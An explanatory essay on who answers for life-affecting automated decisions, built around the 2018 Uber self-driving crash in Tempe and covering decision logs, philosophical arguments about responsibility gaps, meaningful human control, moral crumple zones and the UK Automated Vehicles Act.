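# Who answers for automated decisions that affect lives, and how decision logs help establish it after a crash

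## What it takes for someone to answer for a machine's decision

Accountability for automated decisions concerns who must explain, justify and bear the consequences of a machine's decision that changed or ended someone's life. It applies to self-driving cars, software that guides medical treatment or welfare payments, and systems that select military targets. It is partly institutional, because some person or organisation has to answer for the decision, and partly technical, because nobody can do that well without a usable record of it. Rules on what the machine must record are most developed for road vehicles, and a road death in Arizona in 2018 raised most of the difficulties at once.

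### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and a laboratory later found methamphetamine in her blood. Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) describes hers as the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle.

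Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency for transport accidents, rebuilt the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains their timeline, slightly shortened here:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
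|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
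| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The system never classified the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted no movement for an unknown object, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its own lane. The software also would not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

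The software registered a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed the car to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take unusually hard braking, because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to step in, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash altogether. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

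Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfectly working sensors. The Volvo braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

A camera inside the cabin recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and back at the road about 1 second before. She had looked there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

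All this comes from a decision log, a time-ordered record of what an automated system sensed, decided and did, and under which software version. The version matters because developers keep changing the program. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact, so inspecting the newer program would not have explained what the older one did. A log can also correct a misleading impression from video. Herzberg appears in the forward camera's footage only about 2 seconds before the collision, and after watching it, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that the crash would have been hard to avoid with either a human or a computer driving. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later quoted the remark in her defence in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. But the radar had detected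 Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found it far easier to see there than the footage suggested. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car at low speed spotted a stand-in from 637 feet away.

The cabin camera recorded to the second when Vasquez glanced down, but not what she was looking at, because it could not see into the bottom of the console. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet through which operators communicated with the system, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Streaming records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching it. Kratter and Morrison argued that she was only listening to the show on her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat, and that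 the phone by her knee was a work phone on which Uber required her to follow messages. That is hard to reconcile with her statement to the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and the company phone was on the passenger seat. On either account, her eyes were off the road.

### What the law did

Uber paid first, reaching a settlement with Herzberg's family that Kratter and Morrison date to March 28, 2018, ten days after the crash. Arizona's governor had suspended the company's testing two days earlier, and Uber shut its programme in the state soon afterwards (Fortune, 2019).

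Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). A year after the crash, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote back that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, but she said that the collision video probably misrepresented events and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

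In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its failure to address their tendency to stop paying attention, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's inadequate supervision of testing. Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution. Because she pleaded guilty, the evidence about the phones was never tested at trial.

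At the hearing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer replied that everybody involved was responsible, and the local broadcaster 12News quoted him naming the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg herself.

### Answering, as distinct from causing, paying or being guilty

Both lawyers were talking about responsibility, which can mean several things. One is answerability, the duty of a person or institution to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. Uber explained the one-second hold on braking to the NTSB, which finds causes and recommends improvements but by regulation assigns no fault. The prosecutors could have brought charges over the hold, but the public learned nothing from them about how they had weighed it. Five years of proceedings never quite brought together an explanation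 of the hold and consequences for it.

Causation is a poor guide to who should answer. The code that discarded Herzberg's track helped cause her death, but code cannot explain or justify what it did. Herzberg's own crossing also contributed, but she had no duty to explain how Uber's car made its decisions. Blame is a judgment of someone's conduct that may follow once they have answered for it. An engineer who could show that the braking delay was a sensible precaution, given what the team knew about false alarms, would have answered for it in full and might deserve no blame.

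Criminal guilt is narrower still. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take. Kratter and Morrison argued that Vasquez's inattention could not qualify, since the NTSB had called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. The argument is not conclusive, because a lapse can be common and still fall far below what a job demands. But if a court had accepted it, no one would have been guilty of a crime, since Uber had already been cleared, and someone would still have owed an explanation for how the car behaved.

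Fulfilling the duty to pay can take the place of explaining a decision. A settlement compensates a family, but it also ends the lawsuit in which their lawyers could have demanded internal documents. Kratter and Morrison allege that Uber settled quickly for that reason. They were defending a client and had a strong incentive to blame the company, and the speed of the settlement doesn't prove why Uber settled. Whatever its motive, Uber avoided one proceeding in which it might have had to explain itself.

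### Which decisions, and which cars

Few automated decisions need this much apparatus. Those that do are life-affecting, meaning they can kill or injure people, determine a patient's treatment, or cut off the income someone lives on. Examples include a car failing to brake, a hospital program ranking which patients a doctor should see first, a benefits system stopping a claimant's payments, and a military system nominating a building for a strike. A decision still counts as automated if the person who signs off on it has no time to review it and no practical way to disagree. A caseworker who approves several hundred payment suspensions in an afternoon, for example, is mostly passing on what the software decided.

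With cars, who answers for a decision depends a good deal on what kind of automation was running. Driver assistance supports a human who is still driving. It may hold the lane, keep a distance and brake in an emergency at the same time, but the human must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while engaged, though perhaps only on certain roads or in good weather. On the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 are ADS, although at Level 3 a human must still be ready to take over on request. Brand names can obscure the difference, and the NTSB gave Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, as one example. When a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and two people died, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, Newsday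 reported. Drivers are usually held responsible when using driver assistance, but this makes much less sense for a car whose occupant has no duty to watch the road. Uber's test car had features of both categories. The NTSB understood its system to be aiming at Level 4, which needs no human supervision, but because the system was unfinished, Uber relied on a human to supervise it constantly. Vasquez therefore had a driver's duties even though the system did the driving for most of the trip.

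### Four conditions

Answering properly for a decision like the one in Tempe requires a party named in advance to answer for it, a record that others can trust, someone with the power to demand it, and consequences.

The answering party is the person or institution named in advance to answer for what an automated system does. Arizona had required very little of this from Uber, which did not have to submit an application or a safety plan to the state when an operator was on board. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. If people start looking for an answering party only after a death, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else, and the person in the driver's seat is the easiest to find. Naming one early also guards against a responsibility gap, in which a machine's choice causes harm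 and it seems that no person can fairly take responsibility for it.

Investigators of the Tempe crash could independently check only part of the data Uber supplied. Volvo's own modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their figures for the car's motion agreed with Uber's. They did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB depended on the company under investigation for the most damaging evidence. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and much of what it handed over reflected badly on it. Another company, or Uber with more to lose, might behave differently.

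Someone must also be able to demand the record and be willing to read it. The NTSB had a mandate from Congress and engineers who could interpret what it received. The Tempe police had fewer resources, and Kratter and Morrison allege that they relied on Uber to interpret its own technology. Uber had full access to its records but made little use of it. Its cabin cameras filmed the operators on every shift, and supervisors who checked footage between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

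Consequences can be repairs rather than punishment. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Before it resumed, it removed the hold on braking, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and put a second person back in the car, a safeguard it had dropped about five months before the crash. These changes addressed faults that the investigation had exposed. In court, only the car's operator faced consequences. Her lawyers said she had not known that Volvo's emergency braking was switched off.

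## Whether a person must always answer

After the Tempe crash, the courts punished only one individual, the woman sitting in the car. A principle that some human being must answer for every life-affecting action of an automated system would make such outcomes less haphazard. Machines could still make the decisions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), a law review article on whether people are entitled to have a human decide their case, closes by raising the alternative of a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Someone could prefer that alternative and still insist that a person answer for the machine.

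### Earlier versions

Traffic law had something like this principle long before cars could drive themselves. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". Chesterman (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* that transport law generally assumes a driver, pilot or captain, sometimes because there would otherwise be nobody to hold to account.

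The most quoted argument that a person must always answer is on a page supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The software developer Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what people know about the page's origin. A Twitter user posted the image in February 2017, apparently after finding the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times without finding it, but branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date is one person's word. Its conclusion also doesn't follow from its premise. If a computer cannot be accountable, someone else has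 to be, but the computer could still make the decision.

A British group reached a more careful version in September 2010, at a retreat organised by two research councils. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted the five rules that the group had put online in 2011. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because they were addressed to robots, and real laws have to bind the people who design and use robots. The second of its own rules is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and the fifth is that anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a given robot. The group modelled the fifth rule on Britain's register of car keepers. Designers and users might still share liability, but an injured person would know whom to approach first.

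*Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), a comment on these rules, points out that the first four each combine a statement of fact with a rule about what people should do. The group treated it as a fact that a human is always responsible when a robot does harm, but a well-known argument in philosophy contradicts that claim.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines, where the instructions for use divide responsibility between maker and user. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

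A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually come close to the shortest average waiting time. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one. Supervision would not always help either. People often use such machines because no expert is available, or because the machine works too fast for anyone to follow.

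The full argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias had little to say about the machine's own responsibility. Sparrow (2007) addressed it directly in *Killer Robots*, using the case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and its choices now reflect what it has learned since it left them. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming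 parents for what their grown children do. The officer who launched the aircraft did not choose the target. Sparrow argued that putting the aircraft itself on trial would achieve nothing, because punishment requires an offender who can suffer in a way that a victim's family could recognise.

Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, so morality and law would have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. He argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what that person's reasons were.

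### Choosing to run the risk

The claim that nobody can predict these machines is true of fewer accidents than it may seem. Uber's engineers chose the one-second hold on braking in the Tempe car, and they could explain why. But even systems that stop learning before release can be hard to predict. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, as Matthias noted, so its developers have to infer its behaviour from tests. Other systems keep learning after release. In *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, one AI researcher asked whether developers are still accountable if they only set the initial parameters and the model has since spent six months learning from new data.

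The claim about control is more doubtful. People often answer for harm they could not have predicted in detail, because they chose to run the risk of it. An officer who orders an artillery barrage does not know where every shell will land, but is responsible for the ones that go astray. Sparrow accepted this comparison for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, but objected to extending it to future machines that really chose their own targets, for something like reasons of their own. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but called this "a different point". It is close to the main point for answerability, because the manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes strand people and sold it anyway.

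*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes this reply furthest and calls the gap a mirage. It holds designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking what it produces. It argues that a system being hard to understand is no excuse, because somebody chose to use such a system. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* makes the same point about opaque software in business and government.

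A defender of the gap can reply that answering for a deployment is different from answering for a death. Suppose a company tests its car thoroughly, publishes the car's limits, and has good evidence that it kills fewer people than human drivers. Then the car kills a child in a way no test suggested. The decision to put the car on the road was right, and nobody decided it should hit this child. That is a good reason not to blame anyone. But the company knew the car would sometimes kill, and it can still tell the parents why it thought that acceptable.

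Criminal liability is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch (2015) examined whether commanders could be liable for the acts of autonomous weapons, as they can be for those of their soldiers. A commander is liable only if he knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, and a robot cannot commit a crime because it has no state of mind. Programmers would usually escape liability too, because they might neither intend nor foresee what the weapon did. Schulzke is more hopeful, arguing in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already offers a way to assign responsibility for these weapons. That may be right morally, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the guilty mind that most serious crimes require.

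### Designing for human control

Another reply is that engineers can prevent the gap by building systems that remain under meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

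Tracking requires the system to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people behind it. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies did not meet this condition. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires that people can always follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. For example, a drunk driver is too impaired to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With complex machines, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator. A pilot should check beforehand that his collision-avoidance system will let him do his job. If he did check, and the system failed because of a design fault he could not have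 found, responsibility may pass to the designers.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision, and a human's approval may not satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) use terms from computability theory to make a similar distinction between trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and real back-and-forth between person and machine.

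Meaningful human control is a design standard, so it closes the responsibility gap only where developers meet it. If they don't, somebody should answer for releasing a system that nobody controlled. Tracing works for the drunk driver because he did something wrong earlier in the evening. A harder problem arises when everyone in the chain took proper care. Tracing still leads to people then, but it may not lead to anyone who deserves blame.

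### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap. Holding people responsible includes asking for reasons, assigning blame, and correcting what went wrong. If one of these practices has no suitable target, another may still have one. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a survey of the debate, credits Tigard with developing the corrective, forward-looking practice.

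Other researchers have divided the responsibility gap along similar lines. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, lists four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Its system is meant to supply evidence that addresses the culpability and public accountability gaps. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. Yet he begins his paper by saying that calling someone responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain themselves or that they deserve reactions such as resentment. He required control for both, but that requirement is much more plausible for resentment than for explanation.

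The weakness of Tigard's position is that an institution can correct a machine without explaining anything to the people the machine hurt. A company that quietly patches its software after a fatal crash has taken responsibility in the forward-looking sense, but the victim's family knows no more about the crash than before.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. A choice is tragic when every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a doctor has one intensive care bed and two patients who need it. Danaher says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, handing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. If they hand it to a machine, no other human has to carry the burden, but they get that relief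 only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

This is a serious argument about guilt, and there may be little value in making a doctor feel terrible about an impossible decision. But the patient's family has a different interest, in learning about the decisions that came before it. Someone chose the software and its criteria for ranking patients, and someone decided how many beds to pay for. The hospital can spare the doctor the choice and still explain those decisions to the family. If it cannot explain them, delegation has hidden the tragedy from the people who caused it as well as from the doctor, and Danaher's case for a welcome gap is much less attractive.

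### Whether a company can answer

In both the hospital and the car company, the obvious candidate to answer is an institution, which fits poorly with a principle that a human being must answer. The British group's fifth rule refers to "the person with legal responsibility", and in law a company can be a person.

The case for letting companies answer is strong. The company took many of the decisions that made the Tempe crash likely, such as running tests without a safety division and cutting the crew from two to one. An engineer could explain the braking delay, but perhaps no one person could explain how all these decisions came to coincide. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that business ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which a company causes harm and no individual is clearly responsible. The company also keeps the files, has the money to compensate people, and can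 change the product after the engineers who designed it have left.

The worry is that a company has no conscience and cannot go to prison. It may treat a fine as a business expense, and shareholders who knew nothing of the decision bear part of the cost. Matthias seems to have come to see corporate power as the main obstacle to closing the gap. In 2023 The Irish Times reported his view that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

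If punishment requires an offender who can suffer, companies fail Sparrow's test just as machines do. Courts punish companies anyway, and when punishment works, it is because people inside them lose money, jobs or reputation and change how they behave. A company can therefore answer only while it has people who care what happens to it.

That suggests a compromise in which the company answers and pays, and a named senior officer gives the explanation in person. American law already requires something similar for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports. An officer for an automated system would likewise sign the account of what it did. They would face personal consequences for lying about it or ignoring warnings, but not for every mistake a colleague made. The arrangement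 is fair only if the officer has the power to stop the system from operating, since otherwise they are only there to take the blame.

### Making the machine a legal person

If a company can be a legal person, a robot might be one too. In 2016 a draft report in the European Parliament suggested considering making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* (2016) cautioned that press coverage had exaggerated the proposal, which was a set of draft recommendations still years from any decision. The idea was attractive because an injured person could claim against the robot, or a fund attached to it, without having to work out which of several companies was at fault.

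In 2018 more than 150 specialists in law, robotics and related fields signed an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots, and the European Commission never proposed it. One of their arguments was that a company has people who represent and direct it, while an electronic person need not have any. A robot would also own only what its manufacturer gave it, so the manufacturer could give it little money, leave it liable for a serious accident and keep the rest of the company's assets out of reach. A fund to pay victims is a good idea, but compulsory insurance can provide one without giving the robot any legal status.

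The machine could not do the explaining either. A chatbot can produce fluent reasons for what it did, but *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that such models lack the intentions and commitments that moral responsibility requires, even though people can judge their outputs right or wrong. One strategy adviser in *No One to Blame* thought there was probably little sense in punishing something that nobody can rehabilitate. Some philosophers have not given up on the idea, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes it seriously. But punishing a machine, even if it were possible, would not explain why people had deployed it.

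The best case for some kind of legal status involves AI agents with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that such agents could become economically important, and that looking for a responsible human or company might then be futile. It recommends ways to hold either the AI itself or some associated entity accountable. Courts may well need powers to freeze an ownerless agent's funds or shut it down. For a car or a hospital program, though, a regulator can refuse to let the system operate until someone has registered as responsible for it, and granting the system personhood would make that registration easier to avoid.

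### When nobody was at fault

Suppose a driverless lorry kills a pedestrian and a thorough investigation finds no negligence. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people must still answer for the death. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over a child by bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt.

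Kiener explains this by arguing that people are answerable for a harm, whether or not they were at fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver therefore owes the parents an acknowledgment of his part in the death, an account of what happened, and some assurance that he was careful. Showing that he took care protects him from blame. This is less than strict liability in law, under which he might have to pay or accept punishment however careful he had been.

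The underlying idea comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when you fail to do something you had reason to do, that reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who fail to take their children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, a driver who has failed to avoid hitting someone ought to face the family. David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that people answer only for what reflects their judgment, and this accident reflects nothing about the driver's. Kiener admits that his own argument is not conclusive. Unlike Shoemaker's view, though, it accounts for why the family seems entitled to ask for an answer before anyone has established whether the driver was at fault.

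With automated vehicles, many more people meet the condition. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener argues that both people must answer for the whole crash, because one person's contribution does not cancel another's. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but does not remove it. He concludes that the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsible people.

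Having too many people who owe an explanation can frustrate a family as much as having none. Hundreds of engineers, testers and officials might each give a truthful explanation that covers only a tiny part of what happened. In practice, the principle therefore requires a single institution to answer for the whole system, through an officer who can demand explanations from everybody else. When nobody was at fault, that officer still owes the family an account of what the vehicle did, what risks the company knew about and why it accepted them. The family would receive compensation and the system would be changed where possible, but nobody would be punished.

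The officer's answer is harder to give than the lorry driver's. The driver can tell the parents what he saw and did, but the officer was probably miles away and knows only what the vehicle recorded.

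## Naming the answering party before deployment

When a driverless car kills someone, at least six parties might have to answer to the family: the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of its driving software, the company that runs the fleet, a remote operator helping the car from a control room, the owner, and the occupant. One company may fill several of these roles in a robotaxi service, but with a privately owned car they may be split among people who have never met. Regulators have to choose among these parties before they allow the car on the road.

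### Three tests for the role

The answering party needs the authority to change the system, knowledge of how it works, and the means to bear the consequences. Without that authority, the party can apologise for a fault but can't repair it. To get the knowledge, it must be able to question the engineers and read the test results and logs. To bear the consequences, it needs money for compensation and redesign, and something to lose, such as a licence.

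| Candidate | Authority to change the system | Access to knowledge | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Full over the vehicle, but over the software only if it controls the updates | Good on the vehicle, variable on the software | Usually large |
| Software developer | Full over how the car drives | Best on the car's decisions, weaker on maintenance | From very large to a start-up's |
| Fleet operator | Can withdraw cars and change routes or staffing | Good on daily operation, but depends on the developer for the rest | Often good, with insurance |
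| Remote operator | Can stop or guide one car | Whatever the cameras and the connection show | A salary |
| Owner | Can maintain the car, install updates or stop using it | The manual | A household's savings and insurance |
| Occupant | Can sometimes take over or stop the car | Almost none | Perhaps none |

Whoever controls the software updates comes closest to passing all three tests for the way the car drives. A fleet operator is a better choice to answer for dirty sensors or a car stuck across a junction. Owners should answer for their own failures, such as ignoring a safety update, but they can't explain the car's decisions.

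### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when someone who fails these tests is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water drain away. Control room operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error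 in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The operators did make it worse, but they fail all three tests. They lacked knowledge because the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They could switch pumps on and off, but managers had decided to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe. The operators also could not have paid for a better control room, and one of the commission's central recommendations was to give attention to how people and controls work together.

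Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left two fairly junior pilots flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. As the angle grew extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The pilots could do nothing about the sensors, and because they died with their passengers, blaming them could not lead to a repair or a payment.

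Elish acknowledges that the pilots initially had enough time and training to recover. So a person in a moral crumple zone may have made a real mistake and still carry an unfair share of the blame. The French investigators also listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, and it was mostly American news coverage that reduced the story to the pilots' mistakes. Elish was writing about public perceptions, and her evidence does not show that courts make the same error, though the Tempe prosecution is some evidence that they can.

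Elish gives a counterexample in which nobody blamed the operators. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, and the lawsuits and headlines were about the manufacturer and its software. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The public also didn't hear of the overdoses until about two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, which strengthens the case for naming the answering party in advance.

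Elish also noticed a problem in how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, although people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the failure can only be the pilot's. Cars that hand control back to their drivers can produce the same result.

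### Great Britain's two named companies

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because it relied on a human monitor.

Every authorised vehicle must always have an authorised self-driving entity, usually a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. An authorisation takes effect only when the government enters it in a public register, which must name the entity. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport explained in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the entity will need enough money to update the software throughout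 the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties. The department suggested that an overdraft or insurance might count towards this. That would help small firms enter the market, but an overdraft is a weak guarantee for a car that may stay on the road for 15 years.

If the vehicle can travel without anyone ready to drive, the government can also require a licensed operator to oversee the journey. The operator must detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown or a passenger falling ill. This division of responsibility fits the three tests well because each company answers for what it controls. Regulations may also require each company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. This role is similar to that of the named officer who explains the system's conduct, but it covers only the information, not the driving.

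Other vehicles will need a person in the driving seat who can take over. While the system drives, that person is the user-in-charge. They must be awake, sober and licensed, but they need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act*, they commit no offence through the way the car drives, and section 54 makes clear that this includes dangerous driving.

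The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge is still responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked once they have chosen to leave it. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that the system runs where it is not authorised. Most importantly, they lose it if the car issues a transition demand, a request to take control within a set period, and the period runs out. Even then, they keep it if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with an unanswered demand, for instance by carrying on into traffic when it should have stopped.

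Little of this applies yet. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and they were still consulting on a draft in September 2026. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses opened on May 15, 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists it among the first parts of the act to take effect. The law firm CMS expects the rest to follow in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

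On September 3, 2026, Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service, using cars that the city's transport authority had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles rather than under the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. Having a driver there is a sensible safety precaution, but making the driver answer for the software is what Elish warned about, because the driver can neither change Wayve's software nor explain its decisions. A month later, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), no city in Europe yet had a fully autonomous passenger service.

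### Germany, the European Union and the American states

Germany's Road Traffic Act, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe in *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, still treats anyone who activates a Level 3 system and uses it to control the car as the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. The driver may turn away from the road, but must take over without delay when the system asks or when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope.

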